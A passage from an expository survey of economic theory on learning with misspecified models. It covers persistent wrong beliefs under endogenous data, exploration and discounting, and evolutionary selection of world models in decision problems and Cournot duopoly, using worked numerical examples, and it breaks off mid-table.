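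The second condition, transversality, means that an agent would act differently if it revised its beliefs in a way that its data can't test. For example, an agent taking action *x* can raise its slope estimate slightly and lower its intercept estimate by *x* times as much. Its prediction for that action stays the same, so data from that action can't distinguish the new estimates from the old ones.

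For almost every true pair that meets these conditions, the agent's slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one. The correct learner with two options failed only three times in seven.

The reason is easiest to follow for an advertiser who spends *x*, earns *y* − *x*²/2, and so sets *x* equal to its slope estimate *b*. Let *V*ₜ be the precision of that estimate, the reciprocal of its variance. Each period adds roughly *D*ₜ² to the precision, where *D*ₜ is the gap between the new action and the average of past actions. The advertiser learns the slope only if *V*ₜ grows without limit. Near certainty, a new observation shifts the slope estimate by about *D*ₜε/*V*ₜ, and the action shifts with it, so that

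$$D_{t+1}\approx\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon_{t+1}}{V_t}\right)D_t$$

Each period thus multiplies the gap by a random factor with a mean of one, but increases and decreases do not cancel out. If *V*ₜ is near 2 and the shocks are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the factor is 1.5 or 0.5. One of each leaves 75 per cent of the gap, and ten of each leave less than 6 per cent. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, call the same process in a related model a "stochastic ratchet effect". A smaller gap makes the next observation less informative, so the belief and the action move less. The ratchet effect weakens as precision grows, since *V*ₜ is in the denominator, but Kaji and colleagues prove that the gap still shrinks fast enough that the squared gaps have a finite sum and precision stops growing.

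The advertiser ends up with a belief that correctly predicts average sales at its chosen level of spending, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 such advertisers whose prior was centred exactly on the truth, with α = β = 10. After 5,000 periods, 56 per cent overestimated their baseline sales and underestimated the return to advertising, and 44 per cent did the reverse. The overconfident agent that Heidhues and colleagues studied had to be certain of a false belief about its ability from the start. These advertisers differed from one another only in the random shocks to their sales.

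The theorem guarantees an error, but an advertiser whose slope estimate is off by *d* loses *d*²/2 per period, which may be negligible. Still, a dogmatic advertiser whose false slope happened to be closer to the truth would earn more than the learner with the correct model, and so would have an advantage under selection.

### Rules that escape

A rule that breaks the theorem's conditions may still fail to learn. An advertiser who believes that the return to advertising exceeds its spending cap always spends up to the cap, so it can't learn the slope. But Kaji and colleagues also give an example of a rule that succeeds, in which the agent picks the action that it expects to produce a fixed target outcome, so that *a* + *bx* equals the target. A revision that doesn't change the predicted outcome then doesn't change the action either, so transversality fails and the ratchet disappears. If the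 true intercept is 0, the true slope is 1 and the target is 0, an agent whose prior is concentrated near the true values learns them with probability close to one. Its actions still settle down, but slowly enough that the small corrections keep adding information.

An agent can also escape the trap if its preferred action jumps past the uninformative one. In a second pricing example by Harrison and colleagues, the two possible demand curves cross at a price of 0.95, so sales at that price don't show which curve is correct. As the seller's belief changes, its preferred price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, and the seller learns the truth exponentially fast without trying to. Keskin and Zeevi show that an agent can also avoid the trap by limiting how much past data it uses for its estimates. In their model, small deliberate variations in the agent's own actions also work, but small fluctuations in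 the environment do not.

### Patience and the price of exploration

The correct learner with two options and the advertiser both ignored the future value of information. In the two-option problem, taking that value into account makes the learner less likely to give up wrongly on the risky option. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 times as much as one now, the best policy is to abandon the risky option when failures lead by three. This reduces the probability of wrongly giving up from 43 per cent to 7.9 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is to wait until failures lead by five, which reduces the probability to 1.4 per cent. The probability stays above zero for any discount factor below one, because the value of another trial shrinks as failures mount, while the expected loss from making it approaches 0.15.

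| Agent | Long-run payoff if the rate is 0.7 | If the rate is 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, immediate payoff only | 0.593 | 0.45 | 0.521 |
| Correct model, discount factor 0.9 | 0.680 | 0.45 | 0.565 |
| Correct model, discount factor 0.99 | 0.696 | 0.45 | 0.573 |
| Certain that the rate is 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Knows the true rate | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 |

Patience makes less difference in the regression problem. *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning* (Kiefer and Nyarko, 1989) showed that a forward-looking agent's beliefs and actions converge in a linear problem of this kind. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions on the payoff, the slope estimate almost always converges to a wrong value for any discount factor below one. When the agent is nearly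 certain, a small deviation from the action that looks best lowers the payoff very little, but the information it yields is also worth very little. The agent may go on experimenting, but not enough to learn the slope.

In one simulation, the true slope was 1 and the discount factor was 0.6. Advertisers began with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the true slope was well within the range they considered plausible. After 1,000 periods, their median estimate was 0.53.

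If an agent discounts the future at all, any optimal policy therefore has zero probability of learning the truth in such cases. When regular cases, in which the conditions hold, have a prior probability of one, the agent can work out in advance that its best policy will leave it with a false belief.

The result changes if only the long-run average payoff counts. An agent in the two-option problem could try the risky option in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, whatever it believed, and choose the option that looked best in all other rounds. It would learn the true rate for certain, and the experiments would take up a vanishing share of its time. Kaji and colleagues prove that a policy achieves the best possible average payoff exactly when its total expected loss grows more slowly than time, and experiments this rare meet that condition. Many performance guarantees for bandit algorithms concern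 the same long-run measure, so they do not contradict the theorem.

Deliberate exploration can also be cheap in practice. Harrison and colleagues tested a seller that charges 0.5 whenever its belief comes too close to two thirds. With well-chosen settings, it lost the equivalent of 4.1 customers' revenue over 2,000 customers. A seller that did not experiment lost 27.4 customers' revenue over the first 500, and its losses kept growing.

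Agents that learn may earn nearly the same discounted payoffs as agents that don't. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) shows that under some nearly optimal policy an agent always learns whatever the data can identify, while other nearly optimal policies lead to very different beliefs. Selection on discounted payoffs would therefore do little to favor the agents that learn.

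The period over which payoffs count towards selection therefore matters. He and Libgober compare payoffs after beliefs have settled, so they leave out any losses from early experiments. By that standard, a correct learner that explores enough earns as much as any agent can in a decision problem. Over shorter periods, exploration can lower a learner's average payoff, while a dogmatic agent in the right environment avoids that loss. Suppose a careful learner tries the risky option twenty times and then commits to whichever option looks better. If the risky option's true success rate is 0.7, this cuts the learner's risk of wrongly choosing the safe option to 1.7 per cent. But if the true rate is 0.3 and a generation lasts only twenty rounds, the careful learner earns 0.30 per round, no more than the dogmatic agent, while the learner that gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes earns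 about 0.43.

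## Selection among models when payoff depends only on one's own action

In the two-option problem, each learner had to run its own trials, and some gave up too early. Fudenberg and Lanzani instead assume that each generation fits its inherited world models to the pooled records of everyone in the previous generation. Selection then acts on the models' average payoffs.

Pooling removes the dogmatic agent's advantage. Suppose 99 per cent of the population is certain that the risky option succeeds with probability 0.8, and so always chooses it. Newcomers with the correct world model can read thousands of results from that option before choosing. If the true rate is 0.7, they learn it, choose the risky option and earn 0.70 like everyone else. If the true rate is 0.3, they learn that and take the safe option, and their ratio to the dogmatic agents grows by a factor of 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 per generation.

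However, pooled data reflect what the residents do. An entrant whose world model is wider than theirs but still wrong must use those data to judge actions that the residents may never take. Most of Fudenberg and Lanzani's results concern such entrants.

### What it means to resist a mutation

The analysis starts with the steady states of a population that holds a single world model. These are Berk-Nash equilibria, but a mixed equilibrium here means that different agents choose different actions. Among sellers whose model allows demand intercepts from 28 to 32 and slopes from 3/2 to 5/2, a quarter charge 2 and the rest charge 10. Both prices seem equally good to all of them. The sellers who charge 2 actually earn 68 and the others 20, but selection cannot act on this difference because the next generation inherits the world model, not the price.

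A small share ε of the population then adopts a world model that contains the old one and some further hypotheses. Fudenberg and Lanzani call this a mutation. Let ψ be the original distribution of actions and ψₜ(ε) the distribution *t* generations after the mutation. The equilibrium resists the mutation if

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\;\lim_{t\to\infty}\;\psi_t(\varepsilon)=\psi$$

on at least one path that the rules of learning and selection allow. The definition concerns behaviour, so an equilibrium can resist even if the entrants survive, as long as actions return to what they were.

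Selection among wrong models may never reach a steady state. In one of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, three actions succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.01 and 0.02. Two groups both know the value of the first action, but the first group can also believe that the second action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the second group can believe the same of the third action. Whichever group chooses the first action earns the most and grows from 10 to 90 per cent of the population. It then learns mostly from records of the other group's failures, and the hypothesis that best fits them leads it to choose the action it overrates. The groups therefore swap places every generation, and 90 per cent of agents always choose an action that almost never succeeds.

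### Errors that leave no trace in the data

A mutation is explanation-improving if the entrants' wider world model contains a hypothesis that fits the pooled data better than any in the old model. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that an equilibrium resists every mutation that is not explanation-improving. Under such a mutation, the residents' beliefs are still among the best-fitting ones, so the entrants can hold the same beliefs and act as the residents do. If they do, both groups earn the same payoff and the equilibrium persists.

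In a self-confirming equilibrium, the residents' belief already predicts everything they observe, so no wider model can fit better. The equilibrium therefore resists every mutation, even one that widens the model to include the truth. The overconfident agent studied by Heidhues and colleagues is in such an equilibrium. A population of these agents could keep losing about 5 per cent of the best possible output even after newcomers with a correct world model arrived.

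The theorem shows only that selection may leave such errors in place. Suppose all sellers charge 10 and are certain that demand has an intercept of 7 and a slope of 1/2. Entrants who consider every straight line find that the true line fits the records just as well as the residents' line. If the entrants happen to favour the true line, they charge 2, earn 68 instead of 20 and take over. Fudenberg and Lanzani still count the equilibrium as resistant, because the entrants could also have adopted the residents' belief. They chose this generous definition so that a failure to resist would be unambiguous.

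Errors that show up in the data are much more vulnerable to a correct entrant. If a mutation adds the true process to the world model, an equilibrium resists the mutation only if it is self-confirming or the residents already take the best action. A correct entrant therefore removes every error that lowers payoffs and produces wrong predictions about the actions in use. For example, in the population where a quarter of sellers charge 2, entrants with the true line in their world model have records from both prices, so they learn the line at once and charge 2.

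### Slightly wider world models

Newcomers may not think of the correct model, however. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite an experiment by Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel in which people who saw evidence they could not explain made small adjustments to their models and mostly did not arrive at the correct one. A local mutation represents such an adjustment: newcomers start with the old world model and add every hypothesis within a small distance of it.

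For the sellers with intercepts from 28 to 32, the upper limit on the slope keeps their belief from fitting better, and raising it slightly helps. If entrants allow slopes up to 2.6, they estimate a slope of 2.6 and an intercept of 30.8, and expect to earn 51.2 at the low price and 48 at the high one. They therefore charge the low price of 2 and earn 68, while the residents earn 32 on average, so the equilibrium does not resist them.

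The population gains much less than the first entrants do. Everyone reads the same records, so each entrant who charges 2 makes the high price look slightly better to the residents, and one fewer resident charges 2. The overall share of low prices can therefore stay at a quarter until the entrants make up a quarter of the population and all the residents charge 10. The entrants keep spreading, but once more than two sevenths of the records come from price 2, the high price looks better to them as well. By the time they have replaced the residents, average earnings have risen only from 32 to 33.7. Further steps would also be profitable in this example. If both ranges were wider by 1 at each end than originally, 73 per cent of sellers would charge 2, and average earnings would be 55.

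In a second version of the example, a small adjustment can do harm. The sellers now consider intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 10/3. In equilibrium they believe the intercept is 40 and the slope is 10/3, so both prices seem to bring in 66.7. The share of sellers who charge 2 can be anywhere from 7/8 to 35/36, because the best-fitting belief is the same throughout this range.

That share determines what entrants conclude. If it is below about 97 per cent, the entrants see enough records from price 10, where sellers expect to sell 6.7 units but sell only 2, to conclude mainly that customers are more sensitive to price than the residents think. They charge 2 and spread. If the share is above 97 per cent, the main surprise in the records is that sales at price 2 are slightly higher than expected. The entrants then raise their estimate of the intercept, which makes the high price look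 better, so they charge 10, earn 20 and die out. Selection therefore removes only the equilibria that lose more than about 2 per cent of revenue.

The harmful case depends on how one defines a small adjustment. Fudenberg and Lanzani limit the combined change in slope and intercept, so an entrant that uses nearly all of the permitted change on the intercept can hardly change the slope. When 35 in 36 sellers charge 2, the entrants make the mistake only if the permitted change is below about 0.025. If it were larger, or if they could raise the limits on slope and intercept separately by the same amount, they would also raise the slope enough to choose the right price.

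The general rule concerns the hypotheses just outside the world model that most improve the fit, and the actions that would seem best to an agent who believed one of them. If all of these actions truly earn more than the residents do, the equilibrium does not resist. If at least one earns no more, the equilibrium resists, provided that the residents already use every action that some best-fitting belief would justify.

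Selection can also favour a world model that fits much worse. In the second version, suppose entrants keep only the hypothesis with intercept 33 and slope 3. They expect 54 at the low price and 30 at the high one, so they always charge 2 and earn 68, more than the residents. When 35 in 36 residents charge 2, the entrants' hypothesis has an average divergence of 23.8 from the data, against 0.5 for the residents' belief. Fudenberg and Lanzani think this kind of mutation is unlikely among people, who would rarely discard their most successful explanations, but accept that it may be natural if mutations are blind, as in biology. A learner who compared world models by fit would not make this change, but Ba shows in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* that a wrong model can persist even against the correct one when people compare models by fit.

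### Strict equilibria and fine adjustments

In both versions of the seller example, all the equilibria are mixed and easy to upset, because a tiny change of belief breaks the tie between the prices. In a uniformly strict equilibrium, only one action is a best reply, and it remains the best after a tiny change of belief. Entrants with a slightly wider world model therefore choose the same action as the residents and earn the same payoff. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that, with finitely many actions, every uniformly strict equilibrium resists local mutations.

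A single learner can also easily get stuck in these equilibria. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove that a learner who thinks its actions do not affect outcomes can end up in any of them, whatever its initial belief. Neither further learning nor a series of separate small mutations leads out of such an equilibrium.

When actions vary continuously, a small change of belief usually changes the action a little, and selection can act on the difference. Suppose the instructor who ignores regression to the mean criticises everything up to two standard deviations above average, and stops there because of the damage to reputation from criticising good work. Entrants who count a student's first performance at 90 per cent of its value when predicting the second, instead of in full, will estimate smaller effects of praise and criticism from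 the same records. They stop criticising at 1.8 standard deviations, which reduces the loss from misplaced criticism by 7 per cent, so their world model spreads even though it is still wrong.

### Dropping one assumption

A larger change is to give up an assumption entirely. Fudenberg and Lanzani describe a world model as a list of restrictions on the hypotheses, and a one-hypothesis mutation removes only one of them. They suggest that having to drop assumptions one at a time may help explain why Earth-centred astronomy lasted more than a thousand years. Reaching the correct theory meant giving up two assumptions, and giving up either one alone did not improve the predictions.

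A one-hypothesis mutation can succeed when it is easy to see which restriction is harmful. In the first version, if some sellers drop the upper limit on the slope but keep the limits on the intercept, they estimate a slope of 2.95, charge 2 and spread. Once they have replaced the residents, 69 per cent of sellers charge 2 and average earnings are 53.3, up from 32.

In Fudenberg and Lanzani's tax example, a worker can correct a mistaken assumption and still do worse. The worker chooses an effort of 3, 4 or 5, and income equals effort plus a normal shock with variance one. The tax is one sixth of income up to 16/3 and eleven twelfths of anything above that. The residents assume a single flat rate, which they estimate at 21 per cent. Entrants allow the marginal rate to rise with income, and fit a quadratic curve to the residents' records.

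The table uses effort costs of 0, 0.75 and 1.45 for the three levels. (With the published costs of 0, 0.5 and 1.38, a worker who expected a flat rate of 21 per cent would choose 4, not 5 as Fudenberg and Lanzani state.)

| Effort | Payoff the residents expect | Payoff the entrants expect | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.37 | 2.71 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.65 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

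The residents choose 5 because they overlook the steep rate on high incomes. The entrants correctly believe that the rate rises, but all their data come from workers whose effort is 5 and whose incomes lie on both sides of the threshold, so the tax in these records bends sharply upwards. A quadratic curve can match this bend only if its marginal rate rises steadily at every income. The entrants therefore think that raising effort from 3 to 4 would increase their average tax by 0.31, when the true increase is 0.20. They cut their effort to 3, which is below the optimum of 4, and earn less than the residents.

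The entrants' curve predicts the recorded taxes better than a flat rate does, but their decision depends on taxes at efforts that nobody in the records has chosen. They have to extrapolate to those efforts, and the restrictions they have kept determine the shape of the extrapolation. The residents' two errors, ignoring the rising rate and being unable to represent a threshold, partly offset each other in their effect on effort, so removing only the first leaves the second with nothing to offset it. The entrants cannot learn from their disappointing results, because they are few and the next generation's records again come almost entirely from workers with an effort of 5.

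### Why varied behaviour helps

Another example shows the effect of richer records. A buyer bids for an object of quality 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The owner asks a price equal to the object's quality and sells if the bid is at least that high. The buyer then receives the quality plus 3.1, minus the bid. Buyers see what owners ask, but learn an object's quality only if they buy it. The best bid is 3, which earns 2.27 on average, while a bid of 2 earns 1.90.

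The residents think that an object's quality is unrelated to its owner's asking price. When they all bid 2, they buy only objects of quality 1 and 2, with an average of 1.75. They assume that objects offered at 3 are no better, so they expect a bid of 3 to earn 1.85 and keep bidding 2. Entrants might allow that objects offered at 3 are different, but nobody has ever bought one, so no record supports their hypothesis over the residents'. The error therefore survives, although it costs the buyers 16 per cent of what they could earn.

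Now suppose half the buyers value every object at 1 more than before and the other half at 1 less. The eager buyers bid 3 and the reluctant ones bid 2. The pooled records now include purchases of objects offered at 3, all of quality 3. The residents still ignore the link, so the reluctant ones still bid 2 and earn 1.23. Reluctant entrants who treat objects offered at 3 separately see how good they are, bid 3 and earn 1.27. (Fudenberg and Lanzani have the entrants relax only part of this restriction, but with their figures such entrants would still bid 2. Relaxing all of it gives the result they describe.)

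Fudenberg and Lanzani infer that closed groups of people with similar preferences are more likely to keep false beliefs. The example supports this, but the sizes of the errors also matter. With varied tastes, the residents earn 2.25 on average and the entrants 2.27, and under the replicator dynamic, entrants starting at 1 per cent of the population need more than 600 generations to become the majority. Selection slowly removes an error that reduces the average payoff by less than 1 per cent but leaves one that reduces it by 16 per cent, because the larger error also prevents buyers from collecting the evidence against it.

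The result for buyers with identical tastes also depends on what counts as one assumption. Suppose entrants treat objects offered at 1 separately but still assume that objects offered at 2 and at 3 are equally good. They learn from the residents' records that objects offered at 2 have quality 2, and they expect the same of those offered at 3. A bid of 3 then seems to earn 1.93, slightly more than the 1.90 from a bid of 2. They therefore bid 3, which is the best bid, and become more common, although they are still wrong about the best objects. Fudenberg and Lanzani acknowledge that different lists of restrictions can describe the same world model and lead to different mutations. To predict whether an error will last, we therefore need to know which assumptions people would give up together.

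### Entrants who lose but inform the residents

In the cases so far, entrants changed the population's behaviour by earning more than the residents. Fudenberg and Lanzani call this the direct channel. They also describe an indirect channel, in which the entrants may earn less, but the residents discover a better action from the entrants' records.

Their formal example amounts to betting on three coins. The first lands heads with probability 2/3, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 3/4. An agent can bet on heads or tails for the first coin, or on heads for the third. The third coin is tossed only if someone bets on it or on tails for the first coin. The residents are certain that the first two coins are fair, but they have no fixed view of the third. If they think it lands heads less than half the time, they may all bet on heads for the first coin and win two thirds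 of their bets. They then never see the third coin tossed, although betting on it would win three quarters of the time.

Entrants accept that the first two coins may be slightly biased but assume that both have the same bias. The two coins together land heads about 46 per cent of the time, so the entrants conclude tails is more likely. They bet on tails for the first coin and win only a third of their bets, half as many as the residents. But their bets cause the third coin to be tossed, and everyone can see that it usually lands heads. The residents switch to it and win three quarters of the time. They still believe the first two coins are fair, but this mistake no longer reduces their winnings.

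The indirect channel works only if some action that a best-fitting belief could already justify goes unused in the equilibrium, and if the entrants' action produces evidence in favour of that unused action. It therefore cannot upset a uniformly strict equilibrium. Fudenberg and Lanzani illustrate the channel with the history of thalidomide. Doctors began to prescribe the drug for morning sickness, and it severely harmed unborn children. Data from that disaster showed that the drug blocks the growth of blood vessels, which later led doctors to use it successfully against myeloma, a cancer.

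### When agents keep their records to themselves

All of these results assume pooled data. If agents learn only from their own experience, the indirect channel closes because the residents never see what the entrants found. The direct channel also changes, since entrants can no longer use the residents' records and must rely on the data their own actions produce.

For the seller, selection is much weaker with private data than with pooled data. With pooled data, entrants who admit slopes up to 2.6 could at first charge 2 all the time and earn 68, because most of the records they read came from residents who charged 10. With private data, an entrant who charges 2 soon has so many records from that price that the high price starts to look better. In the long run, the entrant charges 2 only two sevenths of the time and earns 33.7, against 32 for a resident. The ratio of entrants to residents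 grows by 5 per cent per generation, whereas with pooled data it more than doubled at first.

The worker who overshot still earns less than the residents when it learns from its own data, at least if workers look only at their records from the previous season. At an effort of 3, only about 1 per cent of incomes reach the higher tax rate, so the worker infers that the tax is nearly flat and raises its effort to 5. At 5, it sees the sharp bend again and returns to 3. Alternating between the two earns it 2.51 on average, slightly less than the residents' 2.53.

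He and Libgober (2020), in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, an earlier version of their paper, prove a general result for agents who learn from their own experience. If payoffs depend only on one's own action, a correct resident model is evolutionarily stable against any other model, provided that it is strongly identified. A model is strongly identified if all its hypotheses that best fit the residents' data predict the same consequences for every action. A correct model includes the truth, which fits perfectly and is therefore one of the best-fitting hypotheses. The others must then predict the same consequences as the truth, so residents who believe any of them choose actions that are in fact optimal. The residents therefore earn the highest payoff available, and no entrant can earn more.

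The theorem depends mainly on its identification condition. That condition fails for the correct learner who gives up on the risky option, because its records from the safe option fit a risky success rate of 0.7 as well as one of 0.3. A dogmatic agent can then earn more, as it did when the true rate was 0.7. The theorem also compares payoffs only after learning has finished. He and Libgober note that an agent with a correct model who still has to learn the truth may converge more slowly than one with a wrong model, though this doesn't apply to an agent who knows the truth from the start.

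The last step of the proof also requires a decision problem, in which an agent's payoff depends only on its own action. In games, He and Libgober find that some entrants with wrong models can earn more than residents with correct models.

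## Why a wrong model can earn more than the right one in games

Suppose two sellers now share a town. Each season, both choose how much to produce. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output, plus a random shock with mean zero. Economists call this a Cournot duopoly. If one seller produces 4 and the other produces *a*, the other earns *a*(8 − *a*) on average, which is highest when *a* is 4. If both sellers know the market, they both produce 4, the price averages 4 and each earns 16 on average.

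A seller could earn more by fixing its output in advance. The rival's best reply to an output of *a* is (12 − *a*)/2, so if the seller commits to 6, the rival produces 3. The price is then 3, the seller earns 18 and the rival earns 9. No other commitment earns the seller more, so 18 is its commitment payoff (or Stackelberg payoff). But this only works if the rival believes the commitment. Once the rival has cut its output to 3, a well-informed seller would rather produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, and a rival who expects that has no reason to cut its output to 3.

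A seller who mistakenly thinks 6 is the best output doesn't have this difficulty, because it sees no reason to produce less. When the sellers were in separate towns, a mistake could change only the seller's own action, so a mistaken seller could never earn more than one who knew the truth. In a shared market, a mistake can also change what the rival does.

### Biases that pay

Economists studied this effect in fixed preferences before they studied it in learners. In *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), players maximise something slightly different from their true payoff, for example because of altruism, spite or overconfidence. A player's opponent knows about the bias and responds to the behaviour it causes.

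One of their examples also applies to the two sellers. Suppose one seller always overestimates the price by τ, and the other knows this. In equilibrium, the biased seller produces 4 + 2τ/3 and the rival produces 4 − τ/3. If τ is 0.3, they produce 4.2 and 3.9, and the biased seller earns 16.38. If the rival had stayed at 4, the biased seller would have earned 15.96, only 0.04 less than if it had also produced 4. But the rival's cut to 3.9 raises the price by 0.1, which adds 0.42 to the biased seller's earnings on its 4.2 units.

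The same comparison works in general. Let π be the biased player's true payoff, *x* its action and *y* the opponent's action. Then

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\tau}=\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx}{d\tau}+\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\tau}$$

An unbiased player is already choosing its best action, so ∂π/∂*x* is zero at τ = 0 and a very small bias has almost no effect on its payoff through its own action. The bias can also change the opponent's action, and Heifetz and colleagues prove that the resulting effect on the player's payoff is non-zero for almost every game with continuous actions and almost every family of biases, as long as the equilibrium isn't at the edge of the range of actions. Some bias therefore raises the player's payoff, and selection on payoffs cannot lead to a population in which everyone is unbiased. The theorem doesn't establish which direction of bias helps.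 If a little altruism helps in some game, a little spite hurts. The theorem also implies that a player can usually gain by hiring someone with different preferences to play on its behalf.

This argument relies on small changes in action, so it doesn't apply to games with only a few actions. For those, Heifetz and colleagues cite a result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya from *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In a symmetric game, unbiased players are vulnerable in any symmetric equilibrium with a lower payoff than the best symmetric outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players defect although both would earn more if they cooperated.

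Heller and Winter's *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) applies the idea to beliefs about the opponent. In its Cournot example, a player who wrongly expects the rival to produce nothing chooses a monopolist's output, which leads the rival to produce less. In the sellers' market, that output is 6, so the mistaken seller would earn 18.

But a seller who could learn might not keep such a belief, because it would expect a price of 6 each season and get 3. The seller who overestimated the price by 0.3 would also find the price 0.3 lower than it expected every time.

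### Adding learning

He and Libgober allow agents to learn from the games they play. Random pairs of agents play a game, and each agent can see whether its opponent is a resident or an entrant, so it can act differently towards the two groups. But it knows the rules of the game are the same in every match, so it forms one belief about them from all its matches. In the main results, agents also know how members of each group act towards them, and can be wrong only about how actions produce outcomes.

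A "zeitgeist" is He and Libgober's name for a full description of such a society: the size of each group, what it believes, and how its members act against each group. In an equilibrium zeitgeist, every action is a perceived best reply to the opponent's action, and the belief of each group *g* gives weight only to hypotheses θ in its world model that minimise

$$p_g\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(a_{gg},a_{gg})\parallel Q_\theta(a_{gg},a_{gg})\big)+(1-p_g)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(a_{gh},a_{hg})\parallel Q_\theta(a_{gh},a_{hg})\big)$$

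Here *p*_g is group *g*'s share of the population, *h* is the other group, and *a*_gh is what a member of *g* does against a member of *h*. The formula weights the misfit in each kind of match by how often *g* plays that kind. A Berk-Nash equilibrium between two groups would use only the data from matches between them.

The rules of the game may also vary over time. He and Libgober call each version a situation, and assume that each lasts long enough for agents to form new beliefs. A model's fitness is its average payoff across situations. If beliefs and behaviour converge, and agents eventually choose actions close to what they believe are their best replies, the result is an equilibrium zeitgeist. As with Berk-Nash equilibrium, convergence is not guaranteed.

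When entrants are rare, both entrants and residents almost always meet residents. Whether the resident model is fragile therefore depends on whether an entrant earns more against a resident than residents earn against each other. The seller committed to 6 earns 18 against a resident, while residents earn 16 against each other. A resident who meets that seller earns only 9, but so few do that the residents' average stays close to 16. Earning more than its opponent is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an entrant to succeed.

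### A seller who underestimates its effect on the price

The duopoly example comes from He and Libgober, with numbers added here. Residents know that each extra unit lowers the price by 1, and they learn the intercept of demand, 12, from the prices they see. Entrants learn the intercept the same way, but they are certain of a wrong slope.

Suppose the entrants are certain that the slope is 0.5. A seller increases its output until the price of one more unit equals the loss it expects that unit to cause on the units it already sells. That loss is its output times the slope it believes in. So a resident stops when the price equals its output, and an entrant stops when the price equals half its output. When a resident meets an entrant, both conditions hold only if the entrant produces 6 and the resident 3, at a price of 3.

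The entrant sees an average price of 3 at a total output of 9 and infers an intercept of 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5. With this belief and a rival output of 3, its perceived best reply is 6. It earns 18, equal to the commitment payoff, although it does not intend to influence the rival.

An entrant that believes the slope is *s* produces *a* = 12/(2*s* + 1) against a resident and earns *a*(12 − *a*)/2.

| Slope the entrant is certain of | Intercept it infers | Entrant's output | Resident's output | Price | Entrant earns | Resident earns |
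|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 1 (correct) | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 15.75 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |

An entrant gains from believing in any slope between 0.25 and 1, so its error doesn't have to be a particular size. Even a seller who is certain that the slope is 0.9 earns 16.5. Overestimating the slope makes the entrant too cautious, and the resident takes advantage by producing more. All five beliefs in the table predict the average price perfectly against a resident, so we can't use goodness of fit to identify which of them earn more.

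The entrant with a slope of 0.5 would have to vary its output to discover its mistake. If it produced 5 while the rival stayed at 3, it would expect a price of 3.5 but get 4, and it would earn 20 instead of 18. A seller that could learn the true slope from this would gain at first. But it would then have no reason to keep its output high, so the rival would produce more, and both would end up producing 4 and earning 16 per season, 2 less than the entrant earned with the wrong slope.

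### Why widening the correct model is not enough

The successful entrant's world model excludes the true slope. If entrants instead considered every slope from 0.5 to 1.5, along with every intercept, they could learn the truth, produce 4 and earn 16 like everyone else. He and Libgober point out that in any game of this kind, if an entrant's model contains everything in the correct model and more, there is an equilibrium in which both groups believe and do the same things. So the correct model is never fragile against a wider one. Fudenberg and Lanzani's mutations widened the old model, but an entrant that is sure to beat a correct resident must have a model that excludes something the resident's model allows.

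The entrant with the wider model might still gain for a while. If it started out believing in a slope of 0.5 and met only residents, it would always see a total output of 9, which fits its belief perfectly. Only matches with other entrants would show the error. Two such sellers would produce 5 each and expect a price of 2.5, but the price would be 2. If one seller in a thousand is an entrant, only about one in a thousand of an entrant's matches provides this evidence. But the entrant could equally well have started out believing in a slope of 1.5 and earned 13.5 in the meantime, so a wider model has no guaranteed advantage even in the short run.

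### The illusion of control

He and Libgober also describe a dogmatic entrant that earns the commitment payoff. This entrant is certain that the price depends only on its own output *a* and averages 6 − *a*/2, which is the average price when the rival chooses its best reply to *a*. The entrant maximises *a*(6 − *a*/2), so it produces 6 and earns 18.

They compare this error to the "illusion of control", since the entrant thinks it alone determines the outcome. This belief is false because the rival's output also affects the price, but it correctly predicts what each output will bring in once a well-informed rival has adjusted. The entrant therefore chooses as if it had planned for the rival's reply, without knowing that the rival matters. A resident is right about its rival's output but treats it as fixed, so it never considers that producing more would make the rival produce less.

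The commitment payoff is by definition the most that an entrant can earn against residents who always choose their best reply.

### When no single commitment works

So far, the entrant has not needed to learn, because a dogmatic seller with the right false belief earns as much as one who infers an intercept from prices. The entrant does need to learn when the best commitment differs between situations, because a dogmatic agent cannot adjust its belief to each one.

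An example by He and Libgober has two situations, A and B, and three actions. Agents don't observe the situation directly. Each either succeeds and gets 1 or fails and gets nothing, so the chance of success is also the expected payoff:

| Own action | Situation A, opponent plays 1 | A, opponent plays 2 | A, opponent plays 3 | Situation B, opponent plays 1 | B, opponent plays 2 | B, opponent plays 3 |
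|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

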